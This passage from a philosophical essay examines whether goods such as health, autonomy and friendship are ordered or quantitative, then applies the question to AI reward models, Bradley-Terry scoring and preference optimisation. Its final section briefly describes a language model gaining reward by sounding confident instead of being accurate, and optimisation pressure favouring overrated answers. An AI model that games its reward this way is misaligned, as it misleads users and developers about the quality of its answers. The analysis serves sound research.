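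Kelleher describes another difficulty for absolute priority. Most people would accept that preventing enough cases of paraplegia can matter more than saving one life. They might also accept that curing enough paralysed arms can matter more than curing one case of paraplegia, and so on down to mild weekly headaches. If every link in this chain has a finite rate of exchange, multiplying the rates gives a finite number of headaches that outweighs a life. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which link has no finite rate, or deny that the rates multiply. Ubel found that the rate people gave for a distant pair often differed from the product of the rates for the pairs in between.

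### Hausman on overall health

In the 1990s, staff at the World Health Organization began a project to measure the "global burden of disease", which required assigning a number to each state of health. Some of the researchers described these numbers as quantities of health. Hausman (2012) replies in *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease* that nobody can literally measure the quantity of health, because "healthier than" does not rank every pair of people.

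Hausman compares states of health with bundles of goods. A basket with three loaves and three apples is larger than one with two loaves and two apples. But if one basket has three loaves and two apples and another has two loaves and three apples, neither is larger. Health has many dimensions, including mobility, eyesight, thinking, pain and depression, and he holds that no common unit measures them all.

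Things that vary along several dimensions can still have a complete order. One box may be taller and another wider, but all boxes can be ordered by volume. Hausman's argument therefore depends on the claim that the dimensions of health do not jointly determine anything like volume. In an example of Hausman's that Kelleher reports, a person with a mild learning disability is presumably in better health than somebody with quadriplegia, but Hausman doubts that anyone could defend an objective way of comparing units of mobility with units of thinking. He concludes that it is *better* to be in the first person's state, not that the first person has *more health*.

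Critics reply that some comparisons across dimensions seem to be about health itself. Someone with a mild sore throat is healthier, other things being equal, than someone who cannot walk. Applied strictly, the rule for baskets leaves these two unranked, because the person who cannot walk has the healthier throat. Hausman could say that this is another value judgement. But a doctor would rank the two without knowing what either patient wants from life, which suggests that the rule leaves out some valid comparisons.

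Overall health is probably still only partially ordered. If one person is deaf in one ear and another has a stiff knee, neither seems healthier, and a slight improvement in the knee would not settle which of them is. This conclusion is weaker than Hausman's because it allows many comparisons that his analogy excludes. It also depends on the small-improvement argument, which is open to doubt.

### Measuring a good and measuring its value

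A shop can price every basket of food, even though baskets have no complete order by size. If one costs £7 and another £9, the second is worth more money but need not be larger. Hausman thinks that health economists similarly cannot measure health but can measure how good or bad people consider each state of health to be. Many of them use *quality-adjusted life-years*, which count a year in poor health as a fraction of a year in full health. According to Kelleher, economists base these fractions on people's preferences, so they measure the value of changes in health rather than health itself.

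Broome, whom Hausman discusses at length, thinks even this is impossible, because how bad a condition is for somebody depends on the rest of her life. Asthma is less bad in a well-built house, and blindness is less bad with access to the internet. If so, being blind has no single value. In terms of conjoint measurement, which Broome does not use here, health and circumstances do not contribute separately to wellbeing. Blindness might be worse than a severe limp for people without the internet and less bad for people with it, which would violate independence. Researchers could average the effect of asthma on everyone in a country, but this average would change when the government improved the housing, even if the condition of people's lungs stayed the same.

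Broome concludes that we should measure what disease does to wellbeing as a whole. Hausman answers that health matters in other ways too. Many people who become paraplegic adapt and live excellent lives, so a measure based on wellbeing would treat paraplegia as a minor problem even though they are still paralysed. He prefers what he calls, in *Valuing health*, public values, which depend on how a condition affects the whole range of important activities, not just those a particular patient has chosen.

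Public values deal well with adaptation, but Broome's objection still applies to them. The activities open to a blind person also depend on technology, transport and other people's attitudes. A number for the public value of blindness would therefore describe blindness in a particular society at a particular time. It would not be an amount of health, though it may be exactly what a health minister needs.

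Economists can also obtain numbers from choices between gambles. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, numbers called *utilities* represent those preferences on an interval scale. The axioms require her to rank all gambles consistently. If she prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* must be as good to her as *B*. And if she prefers one option to another, she must still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of a third.

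Suppose a collector who likes hard minerals would be equally happy with a piece of topaz for certain or a gamble with a 60% chance of a diamond and a 40% chance of talc. If we set the utility of talc at 0 and diamond at 1, topaz has a utility of 0.6 for this collector. For another collector, it might be 0.3. Both scales are interval scales of what the collectors prefer, and both would exist even if hardness were merely ordinal. Similarly, we can learn something about a deaf man's preferences, including how he feels about risk, from the risk of death he would accept for a cure, but we can't learn how much health he has lost.

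The axioms also rule out some structures that a good might have. Someone who considers two lives incomparable does not rank all gambles, although a survey that forces her to choose every time would hide this. Someone who gives survival absolute priority over comfort would not accept any risk of death, however small, for a more comfortable life, so her preferences violate the axiom about intermediate gambles. Researchers who assign utilities to these people assume a structure that their preferences lack.

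### Health, autonomy and friendship

Applying the five tests to particular goods requires some inference from these definitions, and nobody has settled the results by experiment.

Overall health is most likely partially ordered, for the reasons already given, though many of its components, such as lung capacity, are quantities. The classification would change if the doctors who disagreed about the deaf ear and the stiff knee turned out to mean different things by "health". If one meant how long the patient was likely to live and the other meant how well he could work, and they agreed once they had explained this, "health" would cover several attributes.

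Overall health could also turn out to be quantitative. Evidence for this might be that estimates of a single physical reserve, like the one imagined for functional independence, consistently predicted how well patients recovered from very different illnesses. But a deaf athlete might have a large reserve, and many people would say that a measure of it leaves out part of what they mean by health.

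"Personal autonomy" most likely covers several attributes. People use the phrase for the mental ability to make one's own decisions, for freedom from other people's control and for having a good range of options. A clear-headed prisoner can make his own decisions but has little freedom and few options, while a rich man with a severe addiction may have many options but little control over which he takes. Autonomy also differs from the functional independence that doctors assess in elderly people, since a paralysed woman who directs her own carers may be in charge of her life. Hausman doubts that the harm of losing autonomy consists only in the loss of wellbeing, so a wellbeing score would probably not replace a measure of autonomy.

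Suppose two people agreed on all these distinctions but still disagreed about whether the prisoner or the addict was more autonomous overall. They would have to be ranking some overall attribute. We could then try a small improvement, such as giving the prisoner an extra hour a day outside the cell. If this left the two unranked, overall autonomy would be partially ordered.

Absolute priority is also possible. The ability to make decisions would have absolute priority over options only if the slightest gain in ability, even well above the minimum, outranked any number of new options. This is much harder to believe than the view that options add nothing to the autonomy of a person who cannot make decisions at all. That view implies only that autonomy requires a minimum level of ability.

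How close two friends are is a separate question from how much their friendship is worth. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that part of what makes something a friendship is that the friends do not regard it as comparable with money. Chang points out in reply that incomparability is symmetrical. If a friendship and a sum of money were incomparable, neither would be better than the other, but people who refuse to sell a friendship usually think it is worth more. She thinks their refusal shows that no sum below some threshold would be enough. She seems right about most refusals, though a loyal friend might refuse any sum because selling would be a betrayal, without comparing the two. In either case, we can't infer from the refusal whether one friendship can be closer than another, or by how much.

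Closeness is harder to classify. A woman might compare a friend she has known for thirty years with a newer friend to whom she tells everything. Neither friendship seems closer, and one more pleasant evening with the old friend would not change that. So closeness may be partially ordered, "closer" may be vague, or "closeness" may cover both intimacy and attachment.

Researchers could begin by asking people which of their friends they would miss most, which they would trust with a secret and which they would help in the middle of the night. If these questions gave stable but different rankings, "closeness" would probably cover several attributes. If they gave the same complete ranking in many groups, that would be evidence of a single ordered attribute. The researchers could then test whether closeness comes in amounts by ranking combinations of two factors, such as time spent together and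 secrets shared, and checking whether the rankings satisfy the cancellation conditions. If the conditions held repeatedly, with different pairs of factors, that would suggest closeness is quantitative. Repeated violations could mean that it is merely ordinal or, as with the cylinders, only that the factors interact.

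## What reward models assume about the goods they score

Developers of AI chatbots assign numbers to goods such as helpfulness and honesty, and train the chatbots to raise those numbers. A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Developers show people a question or request, called a *prompt*, with two answers, and ask which is better. They use many of these choices to train a *reward model*, a second program that gives any answer a single score. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

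Giving every answer a single score assumes that the answers have a complete order. Some ways of using the scores also assume that the differences between answers have definite sizes.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

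*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If two responses have equal scores, a rater has a 50% probability of choosing either one. The probability of choosing the higher-scored response is 73% when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

This is the Rasch model with a second answer in place of the test question. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by *e*^(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) gives the Rasch formula, with *r*(A) as the ability and *r*(B) as the difficulty.

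Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Since raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, we could also add a different constant for each prompt. If a poem scores 3 and a recipe written for a different prompt scores 2, we can't infer from the raters' choices that the poem is better as a poem than the recipe is as a recipe.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what the Bradley-Terry formula assumes: every answer has a definite utility, and each rater perceives that utility with some personal bias and picks the answer that seems better to her. The formula follows if the differences between biases have a logistic distribution. The method therefore assumes, rather than discovers, that answers have amounts of utility.

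The size of the gap between two scores comes entirely from how often raters disagree. If every rater prefers A to B and B to C, larger gaps always fit the choices better, so no finite gaps fit best. Any widely spaced scores in the right order will do, which means unanimous choices reveal only an order. If raters disagree and the formula is true, the rate of disagreement fixes the distances between answers. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that comparisons never reveal these distances.

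But how often people disagree may be a poor guide to how much better one answer is than another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so the formula gives the two improvements about the same size.

Raters may also be less consistent on some prompts than on others. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that choices reveal only the size of a gap relative to the noise in raters' judgements. If judgements of poems are twice as noisy as judgements of recipes, raters will choose the better of two poems 73% of the time when the gap is 2, and the better of two recipes equally often when the gap is 1. A reward model fitted as if the noise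 were equal everywhere will score both gaps as 1.

In practice, developers seldom know how often raters would disagree about two particular answers. Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with Chatbot Arena, where people had made more than 1.7 million comparisons between answers from 130 language models, an average of over 26,000 for each model. The data for a reward model usually include each answer in only one comparison, so the model has to estimate the rate of disagreement from choices between other, similar answers.

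### When the sizes of the gaps matter

A chatbot can generate several answers to a prompt and show the user only the one that a reward model scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters here, since changing the scores without changing their order leaves the same answer on top. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs only to rank answers correctly and that the Bradley-Terry formula is optional. Their more than 12,000 experimental runs included tests of simpler programs that predict which answer wins, which they recommend as a more flexible alternative.

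Their conclusion does not extend to the usual way of training a language model on the scores. Developers start from a *reference model*, which already writes fluently, and reward the new model for high scores while penalising it for departing from the reference. Khorasani and colleagues give the equation that links the score of an answer to the result of this training:

*r*(A) = *w* × log(new probability of A / reference probability of A) + a constant for the prompt,

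where *w* is the weight of the penalty. Subtracting the same equation for B removes the constant, and rearranging gives

new odds of A against B = reference odds × *e*^((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/*w*).

With a weight of 1, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a gap of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. Two sets of scores that rank responses in the same order can therefore produce language models that behave differently.

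The sizes of the gaps also matter when the outcome is uncertain. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so developers may have to choose between a model that always gives a middling answer and one that is equally likely to give the best or the worst answer. The table shows how this choice depends on the score of the middling answer. The last column assumes that the reference model gave all three answers equally often and that the penalty has a weight of 1.

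| Scores of the worst, middle and best answers | Highest-scoring answer | Average score of the gamble | Higher average | How often the trained model gives the middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | Best | 1.5 | Gamble | 11% |
| 0, 2, 3 | Best | 1.5 | Middle answer | 26% |

Developers can change the weight of the penalty, but this cannot correct reward gaps of the wrong relative size. At a weight of 1, gaps of 1 and 2 multiply the odds by 2.7 and 7.4. At a weight of 2, they multiply the odds by 1.6 and 2.7. At both weights, the multiplier for the larger gap is the square of the multiplier for the smaller one.

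### Asking raters how much better

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the best language model if its only data are which of two answers is better. Suppose one language model gives the better answer to a first prompt, and another gives the better answer to a second. Two developers agree about which answers are better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. They would record identical data, so any method that uses only those data would choose the same model for both, and one of them would get the wrong model.

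Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgements to obtain the sizes of improvements. They then tested the amounts in *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model. They compared the standard method with a version that uses the amounts.

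In their clearest experiment, raters judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two language models they preferred overall. The models differed only on those prompts. Over 401 trials, the version with payments picked the preferred model 90.27% of the time, compared with 83.29% for the version with choices alone. The two versions disagreed in 48 trials, and the version with payments was right in 92% of those. So the amounts helped, although order alone was usually enough to identify the preferred model.

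They also trained full language models on the data. On new prompts, both methods favoured the better answer about equally often. The version with payments did better when cases were weighted by what raters would pay (56.7% against 52.8%), but worse on matters of style (55.6% against 66.7%). We would expect this if the payments made the model give up small improvements for large ones.

The payments are evidence of how much people care, but they do not show that quality comes in amounts. Whitfill and Slocum argue that money is a meaningful scale because $5 is worth five times as much as $1. But ratios between payments need not be ratios between degrees of quality, just as ratios between grams of food need not be ratios between degrees of hunger. A better check would be to see whether the payments add up. If someone would pay $2 to replace answer C with B and $3 to replace B with A, she should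 pay $5 to replace C with A. None of their three checks on the data tests this.

They also argue that their data contradict the Bradley-Terry formula, because payments across all the pairs do not follow a logistic distribution. This argument is mistaken, because the formula requires a logistic distribution for raters' biases about a given pair, not for the sizes of the gaps between different pairs, as Sun and colleagues' derivation shows.

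Other researchers ask raters to grade their preferences, for example as slight or strong. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on such grades so that a stronger preference produces a larger gap in reward. Khorasani and colleagues treat the steps between grades as equal by default. Their best method, which also corrects for noise and answer length, beat ordinary direct preference optimisation in 68% of comparisons on one set of 400 prompts. But another reward model judged those comparisons, so the result is weak evidence that the steps are equal.

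A reward model could also predict raters' choices well without learning anything about distances. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore proposes measuring how well a model has learned the strength of preferences separately from whether it ranks the answers correctly.

Researchers can change how raters choose instead of improving the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short routes taken by a vehicle that gained or lost points as it moved. Showing people the quantities in a formula, training them to follow it, and rewording the question each brought their choices closer to at least one of the formulas tested. But when the trained people moved to a new task, their choices no longer matched any single formula, perhaps because the procedure was tiring.

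This could help when people are judging known points, as in the experiment. For a good like honesty, it could make the evidence worse. If raters have learned to answer as a formula predicts, the fact that their answers fit it is no reason to think honesty has the structure the formula assumes.

### Two predictions that could fail

The Bradley-Terry formula makes predictions about sets of three answers. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. The gap between the scores in each pair is then 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2, and raters should prefer A to C 88% of the time. A result of 75% would contradict the formula.

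This prediction hardly depends on the exact shape of the curve. If raters' biases followed a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, the prediction would be 89%. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that exact Bradley-Terry scores exist only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here the log-odds are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, so they must be −2 for C over A.

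The other prediction makes the small-improvement argument testable. Suppose raters are evenly split between A and B, and A+ is a slightly improved version of A that they prefer to A 95% of the time. The formula gives A and B the same score, so raters should also prefer A+ to B 95% of the time. If A and B are incomparable, the improvement may make little difference, and that figure should be closer to 50%.

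A figure near 50% would be evidence against the formula, but it would not prove that the answers are incomparable. As with the rice and the cushion, raters may judge very different answers less precisely than similar ones. Researchers could test this by giving raters more time and information. Preference for A+ over B should then rise if the problem is imprecise judgement, but stay near 50% if A+ and B are unranked.

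Researchers would also have to let raters say that they cannot rank two answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who supply preference data generally have to pick one. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that datasets seldom even let raters record indifference, because such answers seem to carry no useful information. They may carry little for a reward model, but anyone testing for a complete order would need them.

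Both predictions imply a weaker condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Any model that gives each item one fixed score and adds independent noise from the same distribution satisfies this condition.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this condition on the choices of seven language models. They asked the models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two cities had more inhabitants and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each set had 50 items, and the researchers varied the wording and the order of the options. In nearly every combination of model and task, the condition failed by more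 than chance could explain. For example, one model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each language model contains several consistent rankings and that its answers draw on different ones at different times. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than one with a single ranking. In the runaway car scenario, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 to about 4.9, compared with about 2.6 for human data from an earlier survey.

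The models' choices about cities violated the condition even though population is a quantity and the cities have one correct order. Describing one model's choices took almost five rankings, which more likely reflect different kinds of error than different values. A violation may therefore show only that the respondent judges the attribute poorly. The experiment tested language models, so it is not direct evidence about the people who rate chatbots' answers.

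### When the scores get the order wrong

Human raters can violate these conditions just by disagreeing. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that three raters are enough. Suppose one ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single set of scores can match all three majorities, even though each rater's own ranking is consistent.

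Developers can still fit Bradley-Terry scores to such data, but *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when preferences do not fit the formula, an answer's best-fitting score depends on which other answers the developers included. This is a reason to doubt that the scores are measurements, just as we would doubt a thermometer whose reading for one bath depended on which other baths we had tested.

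Pooling comparisons from people with different needs can also put answers in the wrong order. Suppose 60% of users would find answer A slightly better than B, by 1 unit, and 40% would find A much worse, by 5 units. If the reward model cannot tell the users apart, it scores A higher because A wins 60% of comparisons, even though A is worse by 1.4 units on average. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof that when preferences depend on something the reward model cannot observe, the scores rank answers by how often they win and not by their average value.

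A reward model may even rank answers in a way that all its raters disagree with. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) study *linear* rewards in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. These rewards multiply each measured feature of an answer by a weight and add the results. Suppose the only feature is length, and three answers have lengths of 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks the longest first and a negative weight ranks the shortest first, so the middle answer can never come first, even if every rater likes it best.

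Earlier work proved that linear rewards fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula can violate two axioms. One requires that if everyone prefers A to B, then A scores higher. The other requires the scores to follow the majority on every pair, unless the majorities form a loop. Nasipuri and colleagues restore both axioms by adding a small correction to each answer's score. In the example, adding 1.001 to the middle answer, with a weight of 1, gives scores of 0, 2.001 and 2. But nobody can work out such corrections for answers that raters have not seen, so for practical use Nasipuri and colleagues fit the linear part in a way that penalises violations. On a set of real human judgements, this produced 16.12% fewer violations than the standard method.

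These violations are faults in the instrument. In the example of the three lengths, the raters agree on a complete order, but the reward model cannot represent it.

### Machines and hard choices

Better instruments would not help if some answers really are unranked. In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter for the collection *AI Morality*, Ruth Chang proposes designing machines to recognise when two options are on a par and then ask a person to decide. She argues that tossing a coin would be acceptable if the options were incomparable or if we were merely uncertain, but never when they are on a par. She leads a project to build such systems, and Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes the project as a one-year effort with simplified models. In one intended use, a program that sorts job applicants would refer hard choices to the hiring committee, whose decision would also affect how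 the program handled later cases.

The proposal depends on whether a machine can identify hard choices. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that a system that maximises a single score cannot identify them, because using such a score presupposes that, of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. For example, two applicants with nearly equal scores might be on a par or equally good, and their scores would not distinguish the two cases.

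Scoring applicants separately on several objectives does not solve the problem either. Engineers often use such scores to eliminate options that are worse on one objective and no better on any other. But the options that remain may be equal, unranked or easy to choose between. In Wang's example, one option is preventing the Holocaust and the other is eating a piece of cake. Neither is eliminated, because each is better on one objective, but the choice is easy.

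Wang also criticises Chang for not saying which kinds of AI she means. A language model trained on a single score can still describe a choice as hard. The complaint is fair, though such a model may not detect hard choices reliably. Wang also gives a reason to doubt Chang's rule about coins. Someone choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona may find neither better, and an arbitrary choice seems appropriate. If so, a useful system should refer only important hard choices to people, and it would need a way to identify them.

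### Does a useful score have to measure anything?

Engineers could reply that a reward model is a tool for training and does not need to measure anything. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls the reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device", and says the Bradley-Terry formula is useful because it gives a simple rule for training. If people like the resulting chatbot better, it may not matter whether helpfulness comes in amounts.

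A single score also has a statistical advantage. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares it with estimating the result of every pair of answers separately. If one score per answer explains the choices, every comparison involving an answer helps to estimate that answer's score, so the same number of judgements yields more accurate predictions. Even when the assumption is slightly wrong, the reduction in random error may outweigh the small distortion.

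This is a good defence of picking the highest-scoring answer. It is less convincing for training that depends on the gaps between scores, because those gaps determine which improvements the language model loses in order to gain others. Developers then need an independent way to check whether those trade-offs were good. Counting how often people prefer the new chatbot's answers is not enough, since a corrected spelling mistake and a corrected medical error each count as one win. Whitfill and Slocum's raters provided such a check when they chose between whole language models, but only for models that differed on three prompts.

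It would also help to say what the score is meant to measure. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and used preferences instead. Michell complained similarly about psychometricians who defined abilities only by the behaviour those abilities supposedly cause.

In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) proposes applying the representational theory, along with methods from metrology and psychometrics, to AI systems themselves. Researchers would start with a relation such as "is at least as capable as" and check whether it satisfies the axioms that a numerical scale requires. Perrier outlines this approach but reports no tests of it. The relation might fail the first axiom, because one system may be better at mathematics and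 another at translation, but finding this out would be useful. The same questions would apply to "is at least as helpful as".

### What happens when a system pursues the score

If a word such as "helpful" covers several attributes, the score mixes them in proportions that depend on the raters and on the answers they compared. Training may then raise whichever attribute is easiest to raise. For example, if raters reward both accuracy and confidence, a language model might gain more by sounding sure than by being right. With separate scores, developers would at least see this happening, but they would still have to decide how to weigh accuracy against confidence.

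If the good is only partially ordered, the reward model will still give two unranked answers different scores, perhaps 1.2 and 1.0. A system that always picks the highest-scoring answer would pick the same answer every time. A careers chatbot could steer thousands of people towards law even though law was no better for them than philosophy.

If the good is *merely ordinal*, a system can safely pick the best answer. But when it gambles, or accepts a worse answer to one prompt in exchange for a better answer to another, it relies on distances that the good does not have. Those distances may still represent something else, such as how strongly the developer prefers one outcome to another, but then the developer should obtain them by asking about gambles or trade-offs, not by measuring how often raters disagree.

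If one component has absolute priority, averaging scores will sometimes sacrifice it. Suppose revealing a user's medical records lowers the score by 20. A one-in-a-million chance of doing so lowers the average by only 0.00002, so a tiny improvement in style would outweigh it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues for systems whose values do not allow such exchanges. Developers could approximate this by first rejecting answers that reveal private information and then ranking the rest. But if any difference in risk outweighed every other benefit, style and usefulness would almost never count, since few answers carry exactly the same risk. Setting a limit on acceptable risk seems more workable, but it gives up absolute priority.

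If a good is quantitative but its amounts cannot be measured, a score can still estimate them, with some error. The highest of a thousand scores probably belongs to an answer whose error raised its score, so the harder a system searches for high scores, the more overrated answers it will find. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano worried that machine learning would make people much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than those that are hard to measure. Better instruments would reduce this danger for a quantitative good, but if the good is not quantitative, a more precise score would only make the system pursue the wrong structure more consistently.
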